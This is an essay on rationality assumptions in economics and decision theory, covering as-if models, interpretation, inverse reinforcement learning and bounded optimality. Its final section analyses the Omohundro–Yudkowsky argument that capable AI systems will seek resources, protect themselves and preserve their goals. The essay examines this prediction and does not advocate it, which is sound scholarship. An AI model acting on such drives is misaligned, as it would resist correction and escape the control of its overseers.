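Physicists have a theory of air resistance that helps them predict where the formula will fail, but a forecaster who does not know why a model works has no such theory to use. Suppose a forecaster has assumed for a year that the factory's purchasing agent maximises expected utility. The probability that the port is open has been 0.8 all year, and the agent has always ordered from A, as predicted. The agent might be the machine with circuits or the program with a list, and only the machine would switch to B if the probability fell to 0.6. The forecaster cannot tell which it is from the year of correct predictions, but could by looking inside the agent.

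In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman compares a theory to a used car. Even a buyer who only wants a car that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably has reason to inspect the engine, because a test drive samples very little of the car's future performance. A mechanic who examines the engine can say how the car is likely to cope with new conditions, and what to repair when it breaks down. Hausman thinks Friedman's argument persuades economists because they overlook the difference between what makes a theory good and how we can tell that it is good. He grants that inspection matters less for a car with a long record, and that some faults are harmless, such as a broken air-conditioner in Alaska.

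Friedman could reply that the forecaster should note that the model fails when the port is unreliable and stop using it in those cases. This is reasonable when a wrong forecast does little harm. But the forecaster then learns each limit of the model only by making a mistake, which is a poor method if one missed delivery can close the factory.

Herbert Simon (1963), in *Testability and Approximation*, doubted that economists had the record of success that Friedman relied on. He separated three claims: that firms want to maximise profits, that they can work out how to do so, and that actual prices and quantities are the ones that maximise profits. For Friedman, the first two may be false as long as the third is true. Simon replied that nobody had ever observed the third, because an economist is no better than the firm at finding the most profitable price. Economists derive it from the first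 two claims, and there is much evidence against the second.

Simon still accepted idealised models. Under his "principle of continuity of approximation", a model's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are sufficiently close to its assumptions. It is hard to know what counts as sufficiently close. *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* (Lehtinen and Kuorikoski 2007) cites models by George Akerlof and Janet Yellen in which people lose almost nothing by being slightly irrational, yet the results for the economy change dramatically. A modeller therefore has to check how much each conclusion depends on each false assumption.

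### Which false assumptions matter

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski distinguish models that correctly describe people's thoughts from models that correctly describe only their behaviour. The equations of motion, for example, fit a billiard player's shots even though he doesn't think in those terms. Anyone who relies on a model of the second kind needs a reason to expect behaviour to keep matching it. Competition sometimes provides one. In the United States, people constantly start new churches, and each church depends on its members' donations, so churches that don't offer what their members want tend to disappear, whether or not any preacher thinks like a businessman. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski reject this argument where there is neither a market nor any other adequate selection process.

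In his 1971 model of bureaucracy, William Niskanen assumed that officials maximise their budgets, because their salaries, power and reputation grow with the budget. He concluded that public bureaus produce more than the public wants. But the legislature controls the money, and an official may win promotion to another bureau by cutting spending. Nothing forces officials to maximise their budgets, and if they don't, Niskanen's conclusion doesn't follow.

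Other conclusions hold even if the modeller drops the assumption of rationality altogether. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that the main results of demand theory also hold for people who choose at random or stick to their old choices as far as they can. For example, suppose a shopper spends 60 on apples and bread, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely. On average, the shopper spends 30 on apples, which buys 15 apples at a price of 2 but only 10 at a price of 3, so demand falls as the price rises even though the shopper has no preferences. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let "zero-intelligence" programs trade by making random bids and offers, and the market still allocated goods efficiently.

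In these cases the limit on what people can spend explains the result, and maximisation is only a convenient assumption. Unlike Friedman's argument, this explanation gives the forecaster a reason to trust the prediction with unfamiliar shoppers and to distrust it once they can buy on credit. Few conclusions are this secure. Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated by race even if people only want to avoid being heavily outnumbered, so his result holds for a wide range of preferences, but it would fail if people were completely indifferent to their neighbours' race. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski put the burden of proof on whoever uses the unrealistic assumption, although they admit that checking whether a result depends on it is often difficult or impossible.

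### Davidson and Dennett on interpretation

A forecaster can replace the assumption that agents maximise with the assumption that they choose at random whenever both predict equally well. If we use the model to interpret agents, we can't give up rationality as freely and still describe them as having beliefs and desires.

Donald Davidson's argument starts from how we work out what people think. When a man drinks from a glass, we can infer that he wants water if we know he believes the glass contains water, and we can infer the belief if we know the desire. We can't infer either from his behaviour alone, so we choose a belief and a desire that together make drinking reasonable and fit whatever else he does. According to Davidson, this commits us to finding a large degree of rationality and consistency in him, by our own standards.

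This allows people to be mistaken about some things. Someone who calls a ketch a yawl (a similar kind of sailing boat) may have poor eyesight, or a normally reliable friend may have misinformed him. Neither would make his mistake irrational. But Davidson thought some principles were indispensable. He compared ascribing attitudes to measuring length. We can assign lengths to objects only because "longer than" is transitive, and he argued that we can likewise ascribe preferences only to someone whose attitudes have a suitable structure. He thought transitivity was part of what it means to prefer one thing to another.

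Daniel Dennett recommends the "intentional stance", in which we predict that a system will do what is rational given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (Grüne-Yanoff 2008) explains that Dennett's standard of rationality is more practical than Davidson's. Dennett counts a way of thinking as rational if it works most of the time in the situations for which it developed, even if it occasionally malfunctions. He says that when people are not rational even in this sense, we can no longer describe them in the ordinary terms of belief and desire.

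### Tiefensee's argument that the debate rests on a mistake

Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, uses Davidson's view against both the causal reading, which she calls realism, and the as-if reading, which she calls instrumentalism. The dispute is about the assumption that an agent chooses the best means to its ends, given its beliefs. She sets aside the formula for expected utility, which she thinks can only be an as-if claim.

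| Claim about the assumption | Realists | Instrumentalists | Tiefensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an empirical claim about unobservable processes | Yes | No | No |
| Whether actual agents satisfy it is an open question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actual agents satisfy it | Yes | No, or no opinion | Yes, or they would not be agents |

She begins by arguing that "rational" is a normative word. We approve of rational choices and criticise irrational ones. We also expect people's judgements about what is rational to motivate them. If John wants to go to Berlin and agrees that the train is the most rational way to get there, we expect him to take the train.

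Next she argues, from Davidson's account of interpretation, that rationality is constitutive of agency, meaning that nothing can be an agent without it. We use standards of rationality to ascribe beliefs and desires, so we can't first discover what someone believes and wants and then check whether the combination is rational. If we could not make sense of something's movements in this way, it would have no beliefs, desires or actions.

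If both steps are correct, we already accept that something is rational when we treat it as an agent. Realists would then be wrong to think that experiments can confirm or refute the assumption of rationality, and instrumentalists would be wrong to treat it as a fiction that may be false of actual agents.

One objection is that people are often irrational. They are weak-willed, they believe what they want to believe, and they change their choices when someone rewords the options. Tiefensee replies that her argument excludes only global irrationality. An agent can have local lapses as long as we can still make sense of it as a whole. She says that how many lapses are too many is a further normative question.

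This reply is reasonable, but it reopens much of the dispute. People who give the usual answers to the Allais problem are plainly agents, so it remains an empirical question whether people satisfy independence and whether it influences their choices. Tiefensee accepts a similar point about self-interest. Unselfish people are still agents, so we can ask whether people are selfish or whether economists merely assume it. The same must be true of any axiom that an agent can break and still be intelligible.

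Tiefensee also doesn't show that instrumentalists must take a position on agency. After settling how much rationality an agent needs, we still have to find out whether a particular program has that much, and a forecaster may not care whether it does. Friedman could predict where leaves would grow without deciding whether leaves are agents. Tiefensee accepts that people who want only accurate predictions can assume anything they like.

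### Intelligible but irrational: Grüne-Yanoff's three cases

Grüne-Yanoff rejects the claim that we must present people as rational to explain their actions by their beliefs and desires. He thinks it is enough to make the action intelligible by stating a rule that leads from the ascribed attitudes to the action. The rule must be general, and it must exclude some behaviour. The rules for Arthur Prior's invented connective "tonk" fail the second condition. They allow anyone who believes p to infer "p tonk q", and then to infer q from "p tonk q", whatever q is. Because we could fit these rules to any behaviour, they would not explain why a person acted as they did.

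His first case is Wason's card selection task, in which most people fail to turn over a card that could prove the rule false. Grüne-Yanoff explains this by attributing a weakened logic to them. If the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other, they infer "even" from "A" but do not infer "not A" from "not even".

The second case is a competent English speaker who sometimes denies what is in front of her. She does this when she believes that p would lead to q and strongly wants q not to happen. From these two attitudes she concludes that p is false. For example, a buyer who believes he would lose his bonus if the port closed might conclude that it is open.

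The third case comes from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions. More infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. The customs were centuries old, and parents kept to them even though they could presumably see that more children survived elsewhere. Some women had a good reason to conform, such as one who moved to Bavaria from northern Germany and faced condemnation and threats for breastfeeding. But such pressure seems to have been rare, and most mothers apparently just did what the women around them did.

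These cases are not equally strong. Oaksford and Chater have defended common answers to the card task as a sensible way to search for information, so a follower of Davidson can say that people are rational there by another standard. The mothers are a better case against Davidson than against Dennett, because copying one's neighbours is often a good way to learn, and Dennett asks only that a method work most of the time. The wishful thinker is harder to excuse, because nobody defends inferring a fact from a wish. Yet we can test the explanation, since if someone insured the buyer's bonus, the buyer should become more willing to believe that the port has closed.

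Even the wishful thinker must be sensible about many other things. We know what she is denying only because she normally uses English as other people do. She must also go on believing the unwelcome news that p would lead to q. If she reasoned wishfully about this too, she would drop the belief and have no reason to deny p. Grüne-Yanoff himself says that it is meaningless to ascribe to someone a belief and its negation at the same time.

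He can accept this much coherence because he regards it as a demand on the person giving the explanation, not on the agent. Theories in the natural sciences also have to describe regularities that people can grasp, but this doesn't make the objects they describe, such as planets, rational. This distinction seems right, because we can explain what an animal or a machine does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it even if it doesn't reason in any ordinary sense and can't be criticised for reasoning badly.

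Transitivity is not indispensable either. Grüne-Yanoff answers Davidson's comparison with length by citing Thomas Schwartz, who in 1972 defined how an agent with intransitive preferences could choose. Suppose the purchasing agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, uses a simpler rule. It goes down a list of suppliers and keeps the winner of each comparison. It chooses C if the list is A, B, C, and A if the list is B, C, A. Its preferences explain its orders even though they are cyclic. Davidson is right that we need a pattern to ascribe attitudes, but we need not approve of that pattern.

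### What behaviour reveals about goals and rationality

Defenders of Davidson also argue that behaviour fits too many combinations of attitudes unless we assume rationality. Grüne-Yanoff answers that we can start from this assumption and correct it when predictions fail. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough evidence for such corrections if we want to learn an agent's goals.

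In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent and infers its reward function, a list of numbers measuring how good each action is in each situation. The agent's *policy* specifies what it does in each situation. Its *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The program is given the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

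Suppose the purchasing agent orders from A when the port is forecast to be open and from B when it is forecast to close. At least three explanations fit this pattern perfectly.

| Planner | Rewards for A and B, open port forecast | Rewards for A and B, closure forecast | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | A, then B |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | A, then B |
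| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | A, then B |

The first agent gets what it wants every time, the second gets what it least wants, and the third wants nothing. In fact, any reward function whatever is compatible with the policy, because we can always combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy. (Theorists gain a similar freedom if they let utilities depend on whole histories, which matters for predictions about advanced AI.)

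A forecaster can use any row of the table, but someone who wants to help the agent needs to know which row is correct. If the first row were correct and a helper believed the second, it would try to get the agent the opposite of what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, everything it has observed is compatible with some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

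When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour determines the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. But we can build each of the three pairs in the table by adding a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are about as short as possible. We can also turn any pair into another that fits by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse them back, which adds almost nothing to the length.

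An account we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must specify the agent's biases, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all the comparisons of length assume a sensible programming language. But the reversed pair is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to determine whether an agent is pursuing its goals or frustrating them.

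More observations do not help with the reversed pair, because it implies the same behaviour in every situation. Looking inside the agent would help more, since an engineer could see whether the program follows a list or compares numbers, and whether it picks the highest or the lowest. But to conclude that the numbers represent what the agent wants, the engineer would still have to assume something about how wants relate to action. One could instead assume that people are good at pursuing the goals evolution selected them for, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that human goals are certainly different from those.

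They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. This supports part of Davidson's view, since we cannot infer desires from behaviour without assuming something about how the agent reasons. But we need not assume that it reasons well. If we knew that a buyer was a wishful thinker, we could use that to infer his desires too. The theorem therefore fits Grüne-Yanoff's requirement of intelligibility better than a requirement of rationality.

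### Progress since the planner–reward result

More recent work has made most progress on a narrower problem, in which the observer already knows how the agent plans. Even then, behaviour in one environment does not determine the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the alternatives that fit equally well. If r(s,a) is the reward for action a in situation s, we can replace it with

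r(s,a) + β Σ h(s′)·p(s′|s,a) − h(s)

where h assigns any number we like to each situation, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and β is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. For example, let h be 5 for a full warehouse and 0 otherwise, and let β be 0.9. An action that is certain to fill the warehouse now earns an extra 4.5, but whatever the agent does next costs it 5, which is worth 4.5 at the time of the first action. The changes cancel, so the agent has no reason to behave differently.

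*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. More observation can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one created by the reversed pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof from 2021 that the rewards are determined, except for a constant, if we observe the agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different effects. The proof doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes the planner is known.

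*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still accepts their result, and says that methods based on behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. It considers learning that relationship from cases where the rewards are known. This approach is an advance if an engineer can set a program's rewards and watch what it does. It is harder to use with people, because an experimenter can set their pay but not how much they care about fairness, as the ultimatum game shows. In either case, the observer has to assume that the agent will plan the same way when the rewards are unknown.

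*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead examines which actions remain possible when the environment changes and we are unsure how the agent thinks the world works. Suppose we know that the purchasing agent maximises expected utility and has the utilities in the original table. Its orders from A show only that it puts the probability of a closure at one third or less. If it learns that closures will become half as likely, we can be sure it will keep ordering from A. If it learns they will become twice as likely, it may order from either supplier. An agent that started at 0.1 will put the probability at 0.2 and stay with A, while one that started at 0.3 will put it at 0.6 and switch to B.

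## What an ideal model requires of a limited agent

An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has a probability for every event, and its probabilities are always consistent with one another. If a port closure depends on thirty factors that can each be present or absent, the agent has to keep its probabilities consistent across more than a billion combinations (2³⁰). The philosopher Julia Staffel explains in University of Colorado Boulder's *Philosopher explores what it means be imperfectly rational* (2021) that people cannot be perfectly rational, partly because our brains are limited and partly because some of the reasoning is too complex. She asks how models of ideal reasoning are relevant to us if we can never reason that well.

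### Two kinds of idealisation

An idealisation is a deliberate departure from the facts in a model. A physicist can defend treating water as incompressible by showing that compression makes little difference to how it flows through a pipe. A forecaster can likewise defend assuming that the purchasing agent has unlimited time by showing that a hurried agent places nearly the same orders. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, doubts that scientists can usually isolate a distortion and show that it is harmless. He would instead justify idealised models by universality, the sharing of some patterns of behaviour by systems with very different details. Becker's result about demand seems to be an example, since shoppers buy less when the price rises whether they maximise or choose at random.

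Neither defence applies to an idealisation that sets a standard. If the purchasing agent's preferences are cyclic, a model with transitive preferences describes it badly, but on the normative reading we keep the assumption because it concerns what the agent's preferences ought to be like. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, call this a normative idealisation, in contrast to descriptive idealisations, which are false statements about the agent that make a model easier to handle. The distinction comes from Mark Colyvan, who points out that normative models usually contain both kinds and argues that modellers justify idealisations in much the same way in normative and descriptive work.

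Beck and Jahn think that transitivity is the only axiom of expected utility theory that is clearly a normative idealisation. They regard independence as disputed and continuity as a mathematical convenience. Completeness is usually a descriptive idealisation too, because an agent that finds two options incomparable may be right.

This is awkward for anyone who uses the model to give advice. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt and colleagues asked people to rank medical treatments. Some treatments guaranteed a number of extra years of life, while others gave a chance of extra years and a risk of immediate death. The researchers fitted a descriptive model to the answers and derived from it an expected utility model, meant to show how each person should have ranked the treatments. But suppose a patient has no view on how five guaranteed years compare with a risky chance of twenty. The expected utility model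 still ranks the two options, and it is unclear why the patient should follow a ranking that depends on the false assumption that they have a view.

One answer is that the assumptions are close enough to the truth. Beck and Jahn reply that what counts as "close enough" depends on the model's purpose. The purpose here is to give correct advice, so we would need to know the correct advice before we could judge the assumptions, and then we would hardly need the model.

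This reply goes too far, because we can often test an assumption without knowing the right answer. Suppose the purchasing agent's utilities are vague, so that each number in the original table could be up to 5 higher or lower. Ordering from A is then worth between 77 and 87, and ordering from B between 65 and 75. A is always better, so the false precision is harmless for this order. Beck and Jahn object that replacing an assumption always changes some results, so we have to know which results matter. But the factory knows that the choice of supplier matters, even before it knows which supplier is better. The test doesn't help if the agent cannot compare a cheap, unreliable delivery with an expensive, reliable one at all, because then the modeller has to invent the utilities.

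Beck and Jahn tentatively prefer a different account, on which a normative model captures the pattern in verdicts we are already sure of and extends it to cases where we are unsure. A buyer who is confident about small orders could use the model to decide about a large one. This account allows a model to have false assumptions, but it gives the model only as much authority as the original verdicts have. The buyer also needs a reason to think that the large order fits the same pattern as the small ones. In *Normative Modeling*, Titelbaum (2021) lists a formal framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability among the central elements of any model. It may be sensible to conclude that the choice facing the patient without a view lies outside the model's domain. Theorists can also extend the domain by removing an idealisation, which is how Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision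 Sciences*, describes progress in normative models of choice.

### Norms that nobody can satisfy

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends norms for belief that no human brain can satisfy, and she thinks that some of her points extend to choice. Such norms seem to conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can". On her account, you ought to do the best thing possible in the circumstances, and the context determines which circumstances we treat as fixed.

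Her example is Kerry, who ought to return her library books by six o'clock. At 5:40 she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and apply the library's rules, but the second treats her lateness as fixed. Similarly, you ought never to forget your evidence, but if you have forgotten some of it, your beliefs ought to fit what you remember. An ideal theory of rationality treats no mental limits as fixed, whereas a non-ideal theory treats some as fixed.

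This explains how an ideal norm can apply to an agent that cannot comply with it, but it doesn't show that the norm is useful. Amartya Sen argued against ideal theories of justice by pointing out that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. Carr replies that only the ideal standard is free of convention and arbitrary choices. When we judge ordinary people, we excuse slow calculation and poor memory but not overconfidence or bias, even though all of these are common and people can reduce them a little with practice. She finds no non-arbitrary line between an excuse and a fault.

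Carr also argues that ordinary standards can forbid good reasoning. She borrows from Sinan Dogramaci the case of Fictional Lagrange, who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but we would call it a lucky guess. She explains this by saying that we can learn from one another only if we share a small set of rules that all of us can follow, and that the choice of rules is partly a matter of convention. A simpler explanation is that someone who makes such leaps usually has no evidence that they are reliable. If Fictional Lagrange had been right about a hundred theorems in a row, many people would start to trust him. But the simpler explanation wouldn't help us decide which mental limits to excuse, so it doesn't affect that part of Carr's argument.

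*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies more directly, arguing that we have to confirm that results about idealised thinkers also hold in other contexts. One such result is that an ideal thinker's degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, obey the laws of probability. This result alone does not establish that a thinker whose credences break these laws should bring them into line however it can.

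### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The agent could restore coherence by lowering its credence in heads to 0.3, but that would replace a correct credence with an incorrect one, since the coin is fair.

The squared distance between the credences and the chances measures the damage. It rises from (0.5 − 0.5)² + (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 to (0.3 − 0.5)² + (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.08. If the agent instead lowers both credences by 0.1, the distance falls to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

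The next table adds two more possible changes and the squared error after the coin lands, when the true value is 1 for the side that came up and 0 for the other. The last column shows the agent's certain loss if it buys a ticket on each side at a price equal to its credence in that side, and the winning ticket pays 1.

| Credence in heads, tails | Distance from chances | Error if heads | Error if tails | Certain loss |
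|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7 (original) | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.45, 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.1 |

Lowering the agent's credence in heads to 0.3 protects it from the Dutch Book, but can lead to a worse decision. If the agent is offered a ticket on heads for 0.4, it will now refuse, although the ticket is worth 0.5 on average. It would have bought the ticket before the change.

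In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) argues that what an agent gains by becoming more coherent, without becoming perfectly so, depends on the direction of the change. For any incoherent set of credences, some measure of distance from coherence yields a series of less and less incoherent credences, each more accurate whatever happens and less vulnerable to Dutch Books. In the table, the agent could move from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.45 and 0.65, and then to 0.4 and 0.6. Each step reduces the certain loss, and also the error whichever way the coin lands, so the agent benefits from the first step even if it never takes the second.

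Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* accepts much of this but argues that Staffel's strategy needs a small change. The refused ticket shows why guiding action well requires more than avoiding Dutch Books.

Credences are also subject to norms other than coherence. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, it presumably ought to match its credences to the chances. *Settling the Unsettled* describes Staffel's "bundle strategy" for such cases, which applies the principles of rationality together to determine which credences are permissible. Only credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails satisfy both norms. The credences in the last row of the table are incoherent, but they are closer to this ideal than the coherent credences 0.4 and 0.6. But an agent that didn't know the chances would have no reason to lower only its credence in tails, and doing so would increase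 its error if the coin landed tails. So the best partial improvement depends on which norms we include and what the agent knows.

None of this implies that people are close to the ideal. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* denies that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense.

### Which part of an imperfect agent to assess

To measure how far an agent is from the ideal, we have to know which of its states are its preferences. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, shows that two theorists can agree on every equation in a model and still disagree about which states those are. She uses the term "approximate rationality" for the project of combining psychology with norms in a single theory of realistic agents.

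Her example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which are like the Xi'an noodles but less tasty, and orders the Xi'an noodles. The diner appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an option that nobody would choose has reversed the preference between the other two.

Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016 that such a diner has a stable ranking of dishes but can observe it only through noisy samples. If the diner sees the Xi'an noodles easily beat another dish, that suggests they rank high, so it makes sense to choose them. Aronowitz calls this the structural model. Her alternative, the dispositional model, adapts Thomas Icard's account of credences. The equations are the same, but in this model the diner's preferences are the tendency to draw those samples. Icard's illustration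 is a board on which balls drop through rows of pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve, although nothing in the board represents the curve.

| | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between two dishes stay the same when the menu grows | Yes | No |
| The diner decides as well as possible with the information within reach | Yes | No |
| Choices always reflect preferences | No | Yes |

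Aronowitz doubts that the ideal theory can tell us which model is correct. A Dutch Book argument, for example, concerns only the bets an agent would accept, so it applies equally to any internal mechanism that leads to the same bets. She also thinks brain scans would not settle the matter without a theory of what makes a brain state a preference. Simplicity helps only in extreme cases. If the diner's choices were almost random, a hidden ranking would explain little, and if they were almost perfectly consistent, there would be little point in talking about a tendency to sample.

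The problem remains even when an engineer can read a program's code. Suppose the purchasing program stores a fixed score for every supplier and adds a random number to each score before comparing them. The engineer can see all of this and still wonder whether the program prefers the supplier with the highest stored score or has preferences that vary with the random numbers. The answer matters to anyone ordering on the program's behalf, since on the first view they should ignore the random numbers. It matters less to someone who wants to improve the program. Aronowitz tentatively suggests that even a dispositional agent would do better by its own standards if it took more samples. If so, both views favour reducing the noise.

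### Bounded optimality

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a norm that does not require us to locate an agent's preferences or measure its distance from an ideal. They took the machine, the environment and a measure of success as given, and asked which program the designer should install. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the machine can run would do better in that environment:

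l* = arg max V(l, M, E), for all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E, and "arg max" denotes the program with the highest value. The optimization problem includes the machine's speed and memory, so the norm never requires more than the machine can do.

Suppose the factory's machine must place an order every morning. The port is open on 80 per cent of days, and the utilities are those in the original table (100 or 10 for A, 70 for B). The suppliers stop taking orders after one hour on half the days and after two hours on the rest, and the machine cannot tell which kind of day it is. A missed order is worth nothing. The designer is considering three programs. The first always orders from A. The second follows a forecast of whether the port will be open, which is right nine times out of ten. The third works out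 from shipping records whether the port will be open and is always right, but takes 90 minutes.

| Program | Original conditions | Machine twice as fast | Forecast right six times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order from A | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Follow the forecast | 90.4 | 90.4 | 79.6 |
| Calculate from the records | 47 | 94 | 47 |

The third program would earn 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94 if it always finished, but it misses half of the orders. Following the forecast works best of the three, and making the full calculation, which imitates the ideal most closely, works worst.

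This applies the norm to programs instead of choices. On a morning when the forecast is wrong, the second program may order from A although the shipping records show that the port will be closed. An ideal agent with those records would order from B, so by the usual standard the order is a mistake. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, the machine needs no correction as long as no other program would do better over all mornings. Psychologists who practise resource-rational analysis use a similar standard to predict which shortcuts people take. The machine also does not need to work out how long to think, because the designer has already done so.

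Finding the best program for a machine can be much harder than the problem the program solves. A fourth program, not shown in the table, immediately places an order based on the forecast, then changes it if the full calculation finishes in time. If the suppliers accept changes, this program earns 90.4 on half of the days and 94 on the others, an average of 92.2. To prove that it is bounded optimal, the designer would have to show that no other program the machine could run does better, and a memory of 1,000 bits can hold about 10³⁰¹ different programs.

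Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. A designer can meet this standard without knowing the deadline. Suppose the designer has a good program for every fixed amount of time. The machine can run the one-minute version first, then the two-minute version, then the four-minute version and so on, keeping the latest answer. If the deadline comes after 14 minutes, the eight-minute version will still be running, so the machine will use the four-minute version's answer. A machine four times as fast would already have finished the version that takes 16 minutes on the original machine. A factor of four is enough however late the deadline comes. This guarantee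 is useful for comparing designs, but a factory that has only the slower machine may still lose a good deal of money.

A more serious problem is that the best program depends on the environment. In the last column of the table, the forecast is right only six times out of ten, and following it is worse than always ordering from A. A designer who had tested the program while the forecasts were good would have installed the wrong one. Designers can average over several environments, but then they have to decide how probable each one is. The best program also depends on the machine, which is fixed only because the designer treats it as fixed. If the factory can rent a faster computer, the best program is the full calculation. This raises Carr's problem of which limits to excuse, though in a milder form, because a computer's speed is easy to measure.

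Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, report that researchers disagree about whether limits on computation should change what counts as rational or only what agents can do. They point out that in medical diagnosis people want decisions that are as good as possible, not just adequate. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* goes further, arguing that although resource limits may be a sound basis for research, there is little reason to redefine rational belief in terms of them.

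Bounded optimality does not need such a redefinition. A hospital can reasonably ask which diagnostic program would do best on its only computer, even if a patient can reasonably complain that the best program gave the wrong diagnosis when the records contained evidence for the right one. The hospital's question even depends on the older norm, because V is an expected utility. Someone has to assign probabilities to the environments and utilities to the results, and Russell and Subramanian's definition does not specify what makes those assignments reasonable.

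## Predicting advanced AI from principles of rationality

Russell and Subramanian used expected utility to work out which program a designer should install. Other researchers have used it to forecast how advanced AI systems will behave, whoever designs them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that systems able to improve themselves will converge on an architecture that follows from von Neumann's work in economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, developed the part of the reasoning that runs from avoiding losses to having utilities. Put together, the argument has four steps:

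1. Highly capable agents avoid sure losses. (An agent suffers a sure loss if, whatever happens, it ends up with less of what it wants than it could have had.)
2. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is open to sure losses.
3. So we will be able to represent highly capable agents as maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility tend to seek resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals.

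The argument uses a norm as a prediction in three places.

| Subject | Norm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sure losses (step 1) | An agent ought not to accept a sure loss | A capable AI system will not accept one |
| The axioms (step 3) | An agent ought to satisfy them | A capable AI system will satisfy them |
| Resources (step 4) | An agent ought to take the means to its goals, and resources are usually among them | A capable AI system will try to get resources |

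Each prediction needs a cause that would make AI systems meet the norm. Step 2 needs a proof instead, because it is a claim about what follows from certain patterns of preference.

### From sure losses to utilities

Yudkowsky's main example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible and does not care about money. Suppose Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and left him $900,000. If no rearrangement of his budget would save more lives, there is some price per life such that he buys every option below it (except those too large for his remaining budget) and turns down every option above it. Yudkowsky claims only that Robert spends as if he had such a price, though he may never think of one and may find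 it offensive to put a price on a life.

For choices under uncertainty, Yudkowsky relies on statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, though he admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. As a small illustration, suppose the factory can also order from Supplier D, whose parts are worth 80 if the port is open and 30 if it is closed.

| Option | Port open | Port closed |
|---|---|---|
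| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 30 |
| A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | 80 | 50 |

Neither A nor B is better than D in both states, but the lottery in the last row is as good as D if the port is open and better if it is closed. D is therefore a poor choice whatever the agent believes about the port. D also doesn't have the highest expected utility at any probability of an open port. Roughly speaking, Wald proved that a policy has both of these faults or neither, so a policy that no alternative beats in this way maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities.

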